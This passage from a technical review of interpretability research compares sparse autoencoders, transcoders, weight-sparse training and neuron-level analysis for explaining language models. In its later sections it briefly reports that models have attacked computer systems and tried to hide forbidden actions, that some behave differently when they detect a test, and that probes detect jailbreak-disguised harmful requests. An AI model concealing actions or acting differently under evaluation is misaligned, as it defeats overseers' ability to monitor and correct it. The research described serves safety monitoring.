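The error has the same role as the remainder in Steerling-8B, so without an edit the model receives exactly its original activations.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

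If researchers pass on the reconstruction without the error, the model predicts worse. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits requires autoencoders in several layers at once, which could worsen the model's predictions further.

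Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but represents far more compute. The estimate depends on extrapolating scaling curves, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that finding the right curve for a model is difficult.

In 2026 experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, fully trained autoencoders explained about 85% of the variance in a model's activations. This figure does not convert directly into a loss in nats, because the unexplained 15% could be noise or could contain something the model needs.

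At least some of the information an autoencoder discards seems to matter. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful requests. Probes trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations did significantly worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than probes trained on the original activations.

Users never experience this loss, because they get the original model. It measures how much of the model's behaviour the explanation fails to cover.

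### Autoencoders against simpler methods

AxBench compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model to write about them. It tests two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features, which should have favoured autoencoders. The other methods learned each concept from 144 synthetic examples.

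The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
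|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Much of the autoencoders' poor detection came from bad feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That was only slightly better than counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model. The success of word counts suggests that the synthetic texts were easy to tell apart, so high detection scores on AxBench are weak evidence that a method has found an abstract concept.

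Good detection did not guarantee good steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder. ReFT-r1 learned a direction for both purposes and steered much better, although prompting still beat it. A direction, like a module, can correlate closely with a concept in the inputs but have little effect on the outputs.

#### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen also thought that AxBench had underrated autoencoders because of labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity on a post predicted each tag, and kept only the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher.

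The comparison favors autoencoders, because it sets the best-matched features against LoRA's average on a different list of concepts. The forum tags also seem to have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The result shows that some features have the effects their labels describe, but not that an autoencoder will contain a good feature for any given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

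#### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task where they expected autoencoders to do well, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, and so should generalize better. They tested this on harmful requests disguised with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For the final test, they used jailbreaks and datasets that they had not used to train the probes.

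Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept and the linear probe combined many others. Because of this and similar findings elsewhere, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

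The features did help reveal a flaw in the data: harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, found that simpler methods gave similar help with flawed data. It also found that adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard ones did not consistently improve the results.

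#### Partly random autoencoders

Checking whether an autoencoder has found a model's real features is hard because nobody has a list of them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made synthetic activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real data, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, which contribute little to the reconstruction error. This is a serious gap for safety because a dangerous concept may well be rare.

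The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts of the autoencoders random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. Such versions should do badly on standard tests if those tests measure how well an autoencoder has learned the model's features.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
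| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that the usual tests can hardly distinguish learned directions from mostly random ones. They do not prove that autoencoders learn nothing, because the partly random versions were still partly trained on the data. The sparse feed-forward layers described earlier got their readability scores from a similar test, so those scores are somewhat doubtful for the same reason, although the units scored there are at least ones the model itself uses.

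### From features to circuits

Researchers often use *transcoders* to study how a model computes one feature from another, which a list of features does not explain. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Researchers can then trace the model's prediction through the transcoder's features. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature can also contribute directly to the outputs of several later layers.

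#### Shortcuts in the explanation

A model might complete "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is the" in two steps, with an early layer getting from Kyoto to Japan and a later one from Japan to "yen". A cross-layer transcoder could replace both steps with one feature that responds to Kyoto in questions about currency and directly raises the score of "yen". The prediction would be the same, and one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. But replacing the real model's representation of Japan with one of Mexico would change the answer to "peso", and nobody could predict this from an explanation that omits Japan.

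*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, showed this kind of error in a small logical network whose true circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. For some behaviours, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders produced sharply different circuits, so at least one of the two must be misleading.

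#### Interference between features

Correct features would not be enough either, because they still interact through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, defines *interference weights* as connections between interpretable parts that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. One example is the false connection from "IN" to "utions". The researchers measured each connection's *effectiveness* (how much it changes the output probabilities) and its *helpfulness* (how much the loss rises without it).

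The largest connections were often neither effective nor helpful. One transcoder feature was strongly active only on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, but another path through the attention layer largely cancelled them. The feature depended on signals from earlier code, and negative connections kept it from responding as strongly to other kinds of blank space. Another feature, active at the ends of French and other European words, had its largest outgoing connections to tokens in Arabic script.

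Sorting the connections by effectiveness made both features easier to understand, but some harmful connections remained among the effective ones. There were also too many useful connections to read. Preserving 90% of the estimated total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the connections, or roughly 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would make the connections sparser.

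#### Decomposing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of components. It trains the components so that they add up to the original weights, only a few matter for any one input, and each is simple. In the newer version, *stochastic parameter decomposition*, each component reads from one direction and writes to another. The method estimates a component's importance by ablating components at random.

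The components add up to the original weights, so together they account for everything the network computes. An explanation of one prediction still has to ignore the components judged unimportant, so it can be wrong. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that researchers have extended the method to small transformers, including GPT-2, but that similar interference would also appear between the method's components.

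### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to use weight-sparse training to explain an already trained dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with *bridges* before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder that converts them back. The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix and keeps only the largest results. In effect, a bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose features are the residual activations of a second language model.

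Training combines three aims. The sparse model must predict text well, the bridges must translate accurately in both directions, and hybrids of the two models must match the dense model's predictions. A hybrid starts a computation in one model and crosses a bridge to finish it in the other. Training the sparse weights to make the hybrids match should push the sparse model to perform the same computation as the dense one at the same depth.

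They tested this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. For each task, they found the sparse model's circuit, changed an important and readable entry in it, and sent the change across a bridge to the dense model.

- **Closing a quotation.** The entry recorded the type of quotation mark. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark, and the researchers changed the entry to the value it would have for a single one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.
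- **Ending a line of code.** The entry was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. When the researchers gave the entry the value it would have after "while True", the dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

These tests show that a concept found in the sparse model can identify a direction that changes the dense model's behaviour. Difference in means can also find such directions, with far less compute. Bridges could also help explain how the dense model computes the concept, but neither test examined this. Gao and colleagues chose both entries by hand and call the work preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because explaining everything a leading model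 does would take too much compute.

### Trained-in and post-hoc locality compared

Post-hoc methods have the advantage in accuracy for anyone who uses the model, but the comparison is closer for someone who wants a complete explanation. Bushnaq estimates that the part of a model that an autoencoder captures performs like a model with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the training compute. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense ones. These rough figures measure different things, and the autoencoder estimate covers only one layer, but they suggest that explaining most of a computation carries a large penalty in compute or performance with either approach. Methods with weaker aims, such as giving virology its own module, have a far smaller penalty.

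Training for locality makes explanations easier to check, because researchers can ablate the model's own units without needing a reconstruction. The explanations can also be smaller. According to Gao and colleagues, circuits that Marks and colleagues had built from autoencoder features had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, while the sparse model's quotation circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges, but the models and tasks were different. Gao and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models on identical tasks, but they used the dense models' ordinary units, so the comparison does not show how weight-sparse training compares with a good autoencoder or transcoder.

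Steering has not worked better than prompting overall, whether the concept vectors were trained in or found afterwards. In AxBench, prompting beat every method that changed activations. In Steerling-8B, adding a concept's built-in vector had a stronger effect than a prompt but produced worse text. The two evaluations used different models, concepts and scoring, so they don't show which kind of vector steers better.

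Training for local representations in advance has its clearest advantage in removing knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, relearning biology took seven times as many steps after selective gradient masking as after removal from an ordinarily trained model. The experiment compared the two approaches directly on the same data, but the removal method used after training did not depend on finding the parts of the model that look up facts.

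*Mechanistic Unlearning*, presented at ICML in 2025, shows that it matters greatly which components are changed. The study compared the many methods that look for components sufficient to preserve the model's output with a search for the mechanism that looks up a fact. When a model is asked which sport an athlete plays, for instance, some components connect the name to the sport, and later ones use that information to produce the answer. Changing only the later components could suppress the answer but leave the sport recorded inside the model, so a differently worded question might still bring it out.

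The researchers fine-tuned only the components that perform the lookup, so that they produced a different fact. These edits were more robust to changes in question format and to relearning than edits at locations found by other methods, and they caused fewer side effects. The tests covered sports facts and CounterFact, a standard dataset for editing facts, in several models. Post-hoc removal can therefore be more robust than the usual results suggest. Nobody seems to have compared it with gradient routing on the same knowledge. Removing single facts is also probably easier than removing a field such as virology, which consists of many connected facts and skills.

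Post-hoc methods are the only ones in practical use for the most capable models. By 2024, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and they have since used cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in commercial models. The largest model discussed here with named concepts has 8 billion parameters, and the largest with removable fields has 5 billion. GRAM may be feasible at larger sizes, but it would make only the chosen fields local, and the rest of the model would still need post-hoc analysis.

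### The move away from complete decomposition

Some of the researchers who developed post-hoc methods no longer aim to explain whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly worked towards fully understanding neural networks, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

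One reason to look for concepts after training is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it is doing. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted. Monitoring and investigation both require answers about particular concepts in existing models. A good probe may be enough for this, even if most of the network remains unexplained.

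Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described a project on models that behave differently when they detect a test. He said ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for this project, but subtracting one prompt's activations from another's had worked. Others still hope to understand whole networks. Nick Cammarata, for example, proposes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* to interpret ordinary neurons without a dictionary.

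## The view that ordinary networks are already largely local

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the belief that ordinary training leaves most units hard to read. That belief motivates both training for locality and searching for directions after training. If ordinary units already have clear roles, a developer has little reason to accept a loss of accuracy to make them readable.

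Cammarata helped find some of the evidence for the opposite view. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog units. They concluded that the network stored the car feature as a combination of dog units for later layers to read, and the circuit became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

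### An image network that became readable

Researchers came to believe that units were tangled in large part because they could easily interpret almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with the kind of architectural changes that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. The size of the network and the training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. On this account, problems with the old architecture made its later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools made those layers look even more tangled.

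This may be the way to get locality with the least loss of predictive performance. Developers make such changes to improve learning, so readable units would be a side effect. The result covers one family of image classifiers, and "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgement, although anyone can browse the network and check.

Cammarata also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate units for specific cars. Under the capacity argument, unrelated features should share units in the small version instead. Both accounts could hold, but for different data. The simple examples behind the capacity argument use independent features, so there are no closely related features to share a unit. A single unit for all cars can't distinguish a taxi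 from a police car, but that may matter little if both call for similar outputs.

### One main job per unit

Interpretability scores for language models used to be low. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median unit scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

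Cammarata's preliminary estimates are far higher for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. Cammarata counts the two *poles* of a unit separately, because the gated units in current models can be strongly negative or strongly positive, with a different meaning on each side. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

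Many of the offshoots fit a pattern that Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which a unit comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then extends from there in the same way as training continues. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might call it an arbitrary mixture. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the units that were hardest to interpret, they were also extending to related features.

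Knowing how a mixture arose helps more with interpreting the network than with editing it. The patterns remain mixed, so ablating the "iy" unit would still affect all three.

The estimate of 90% also depends on two choices. The first is how strong an activation must be to count. A unit for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations makes it appear to represent more things, though mostly related ones. Cammarata examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% of units were not arbitrary mixtures. The second choice is what counts as one concept, for example whether similar idioms in two languages are one or two. The same difficulty arose with the quadrants in Bleher's toy network, described earlier.

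The automated tool can also make the opposite error and miss related activations. Some of the Titanic unit's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide and says early reviewers felt lost without a number.

### Switching off the weak activations

Weak activations could be a bigger problem for this view than a dispute about counting. If modern language models encode features in patterns of small activations, as the SoLU models probably did, studying only strong activations would miss much of what the models do.

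Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations among the chosen experts' units to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.058 nats, which would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. They also found that units exert most of their influence when their activations are in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range. Weak activations therefore contribute something, but much less than in proportion to their number.

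The figure of 92.2% leaves out the *shared expert* in each layer, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. The test left this expert untouched. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that counting the shared experts raises the share of active units kept under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the units are ranked together, 12% are enough for the same loss. Most activations can therefore still be removed after the correction.

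inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, a family of dense models, the share of units needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four dense families, by factors ranging from 1.4 to 20.5.

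These counts are consistent with each unit having one main function, but they affect how long an explanation would be. A person might understand all 286,000 units and still be unable to follow how the model chose a single word.

Some of the clarity may also come from the router. An expert's unit can look selective because the router sends that expert only certain kinds of token, a problem that also affected the comparison by Herbst and colleagues. In two other mixture models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. This result may not apply to the Qwen model, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

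### Testing the descriptions

A description of a unit is more convincing if it predicts what the unit does on new text. Tigges and colleagues first traced which earlier units drive each unit and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into *modes* with similar causes and effects. Most units had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A unit for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They had AI agents experiment on the units and write descriptions, which they then tested in three ways:

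- **Detection.** A language model used the description to predict whether the unit would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers ablated the unit and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
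- **Synthesis.** The agents wrote text from the description that activated units more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is easy because the comparison text is random. Even a description as vague as "American states" would probably distinguish most passages that activate the Colorado unit from random ones. Simulation is much more demanding, because it requires predicting the strength of the activation at each token and checks whether the errors affect the model's output. By that measure, the descriptions capture about three quarters of what the units do when strongly active.

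Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic. They focus on a unit's computational role and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. A unit with three well-described modes supports their view, but it is not local under the stricter definition because it still represents several things.

#### Which texts were used

Any such result depends on the texts used to obtain it. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the Goodfire work but noted that much of the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen. A theory of the units should therefore hold on unusual text, such as patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, random strings of words, jailbreaks, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and *glitch tokens*, which make models behave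 strangely. The post also proposes a simple test of whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of units changed with the dataset. The synthesis test partly addresses this concern, because the agents' texts went beyond anything in the corpus. But it only shows that an agent can use a description to write some text that strongly activates the unit. A unit described as representing Colorado could pass the test and still respond to an odd string of characters in a jailbreak.

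### Circuits made of ordinary units

Work on circuits independently supports the Goodfire view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at ICML, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two choices of method could explain why researchers had generally thought that circuits made of ordinary units were much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features.

First, Arora and colleagues looked for circuits among the hidden units inside the feed-forward layers. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs that these layers add to the residual stream, where individual entries have no special meaning. Switching to the hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

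The second was how to estimate a unit's importance. A common method averages the gradient over several points between two inputs, which is slow and often noisy. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention pattern, as constants fixed at their values for the current input. What remains is nearly linear, so a single gradient is enough. A unit's score is then

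(change in its activation between two inputs) × (gradient of the output with respect to it).

They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 feed-forward units. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The model kept nearly all of this preference when all but about 200 feed-forward units were fixed at their averages, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were fixed. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

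The connections between the units were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important units, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the preference. The quotation circuit in the weight-sparse transformer had nine edges. The tasks and the definitions of an edge differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that weight-sparse training produces smaller circuits than ordinary training does.

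#### From Dallas to Austin

Small circuits show that a behaviour depends on few units, but not that those units do little else, which locality also requires. A second experiment, in the instruction-following version of the same model, gives some idea of what the units represent. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important units and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

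Changing the strength of a group usually had the expected effect. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Only the group for the concept "state" failed to change the top answer. Changing one unit in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

This is good causal evidence for the steps, but some units don't match the names of their groups. One of the two units in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three in "say Austin" responds to words ending in "un". The selection by hand also left out more than nine tenths of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

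#### What a unit adds to the output

A unit that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a single effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what units contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about password cracking and on another about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the password tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the unit's inputs did not mention John.

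Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This addresses part of the older evidence for polysemantic units, which came mostly from looking at inputs. The finding is less useful for monitoring, because an alarm attached to the "John" unit would go off for both hackers and theologians.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report mixed results from tests of practical uses for ordinary units. The units detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these units worked about as well as trained methods did. The units also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model, which partly answers the objection about unusual text.

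### Modules that single units do not reveal

A network could also be modular without having specialized units, if each function has its own set of directions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such sets by learning a linear map *Q* that rewrites a layer's activations *h* as

*Qh* = (part for function A, part for function B, remainder).

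They compared three kinds of map. A *permutation* only reorders the units, so it succeeds only if each function already has its own units. An *orthogonal* map can also rotate the axes, which would be enough to separate quotations from French in the earlier code. An *invertible* map can stretch and skew the space as well. Suppose a quotation adds (1, 0) to two numbers and French adds (0.6, 0.8). These directions are not at right angles, so no rotation can put them on separate axes, but an invertible map can. If *u* and *v* are the two numbers, *u* − 0.75*v* gives the quotation signal alone and 1.25*v* gives the French signal alone.

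For pretrained image networks, Saha and colleagues trained the map on pairs of pictures that had either the same content in different artistic styles or different content in the same style. One part of *Qh* had to be similar within the first kind of pair, and the other part within the second. They then found each new picture's nearest neighbours in each part. For Swin-Base, an image transformer, the table shows how many times more often neighbours matched in the intended part than in the other part. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

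| Map | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

A flexible enough map might create such a split where none existed. To test this, Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels at random and trained the maps again. The ratios stayed close to 1, so the maps did not produce modules for meaningless labels. Nor did the method separate a picture's content from its category, which is the expected result because the exact content determines the category. Most of the other image networks gave results like Swin-Base's, but ResNets showed little separation of style. Language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar separation between grammar and meaning.

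The failure of permutations here does not contradict Cammarata. For these transformers, Saha and colleagues used each model's penultimate representation, which comes from the residual stream, not the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. They also tested the image and language models only by comparing neighbours, so those results show where information is but not whether the model uses the parts separately.

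#### Ablating the parts

Saha and colleagues did test this on small recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step. They trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks and tried to separate the parts used for two unrelated tasks. They then ablated each part and scored the separation as the smaller intended drop in accuracy minus the larger unintended drop. A perfect separation scores close to 1, and negative results count as 0.

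| Nonlinear function | Separate units | Orthogonal map | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh (an S-shaped curve) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Both kinds of network were more than 95% accurate on every task. In this setting, the choice of a standard nonlinear function determined whether the two tasks had separate units, with little or no effect on accuracy. This is a second case in which an ordinary design choice produced locality as a by-product, though the network was tiny. Neither kind of network could separate tasks that shared much of their computation, with scores of at most 0.05.

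Another experiment shows why ablation matters. A network had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. A single direction predicted the motion signal well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the larger part that the invertible map had found for motion reduced motion accuracy from 87% to 51%, but colour accuracy only to 84%.

### One job per unit, several units per job

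Even if every unit had only one job, a network might do the same job in many places. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training produces *fractured entangled representations*. A concept is *fractured* if the network has separate mechanisms for it in different contexts, such as one way of adding numbers in calculus and another in physics. Concepts are *entangled* if changing one also changes others that should be independent, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background.

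Their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. The network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden unit's output at every position likewise shows everything that unit does. Kumar and colleagues took networks from Picbreeder, a project in which pictures evolved through a search with no fixed target, and trained other networks by conventional gradient descent to draw the same pictures, including a skull.

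The two kinds of network produced matching pictures, but only the evolved networks built them from orderly parts. Changing one weight in an evolved network tended to vary a meaningful property of the picture, while similar changes in the disorganized, conventionally trained networks were much less likely to preserve the picture's structure. A network can therefore predict well and still be poorly organized internally. Kumar and colleagues add that studying one unit at a time can draw attention away from such problems, because researchers can see fracture only by comparing mechanisms across the network.

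They acknowledge that drawing a single picture is a toy problem, and they do not blame gradient descent in general. Training for one fixed target may cause the disorder, whereas a language model learns from a vast range of text. Cammarata's observations of units that grow into related concepts also suggest more order than the skull networks had. But auditing single units cannot detect fracture, because two copies of the same mechanism would each look like a unit with one clear job.

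Research on how language models recall facts partly supports both sides. Shone and Dunlap found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that researchers usually have to change many units to make it get the fact wrong. Those units generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can understand how the model recalls it, but deleting the fact would still require finding every path.

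## How large the cost is and whether it grows with scale

Some uses, such as deleting a field of knowledge or tracing a complete circuit, need more locality than ordinary training seems to provide. The penalties of training for locality are hard to compare because researchers report them in nats, points of accuracy, extra units or extra compute. For a developer deciding whether to do it, the compute multiplier is the most useful common scale, since developers pay for compute directly.

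### From loss to compute

When developers choose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss tends to fall as a power of the budget. For ordinary models that predict the next token, Guide Labs fitted

*L* = *aC*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁰,

where *L* is the best loss, *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training and *a* is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁰, or 0.87.

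Suppose a constrained model has a loss 1 + *g* times that of an ordinary model with the same budget. According to the formula, an ordinary model could have reached this higher loss with its compute divided by

*k* = (1 + *g*)^(1/0.060) ≈ (1 + *g*)¹⁶·⁷.

If constrained models improve with compute at the same rate, *k* is also the compute multiplier they need to catch up.

| Rise in loss | In nats, for a loss of 3 | Compute multiplier |
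|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.18 |
| 2% | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 4.9 |

The exponent comes from one study of fairly small models trained on web text, so these multipliers are rough. Guide Labs' ordinary diffusion models had exponents from −0.039 to −0.071, depending on how the researchers estimated the loss. Over that range, a 5% rise in loss corresponds to 2.0 to 3.5 times the compute.

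The formula also lets the loss fall towards zero, but no model can predict text perfectly. A second fit by Guide Labs puts the floor for ordinary next-token models at 1.857 nats. If we add this floor and keep the same slope at a loss of 2.8 nats, closing a constant gap of 0.03 nats takes 1.2 times the compute at 2.8 nats and 1.6 times at 2.2 nats. A gap that stays the same size in nats can therefore take a larger multiple of compute to close as models improve.

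### The frontier for weight-sparse models

How much weight sparsity hurts predictive performance depends on how sparse the network has to be. Gao and colleagues compared models on their loss on Python code and the average number of edges in their circuits for the 20 test tasks. Among the models with the best combinations of the two, lower loss came only with larger circuits.

Removing more weights from a network of fixed dimensions shrinks its circuits but raises its loss, which moves it along this frontier. Widening the network shifts the frontier. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. The wider model gave training more possible positions for each nonzero weight. With ten million nonzero weights, for example, going from one billion possible positions to ten billion adds about 3.3 bits of choice per weight.

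Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so scaling up the data may work against locality here.

Even with these improvements, a readable model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a comparable dense one. The benefit of width is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues observed it only in small models, and the method has not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Many units in those models also stopped activating during training and contributed nothing.

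#### Multiplying by zero

Much of this penalty comes from hardware. On an H100, a common chip for training AI, specialized circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other circuits. The fast circuits work on blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, such a block contains about 33 nonzero weights among 32,768, so nearly all of the multiplications are by zero.

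Sending only the nonzero weights to the slower circuits avoids this waste. Based on raw speed alone, this should be faster whenever fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%. Scattered weights take time to collect from memory, while a regular block is much easier to move and reuse. Some chips can also skip zeros if there are two in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles the speed.

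Training would still take a lot of compute and memory even if arithmetic with sparse weights were faster, because it has to update the zeroed weights and the optimizer keeps running averages for all of them. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, so Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

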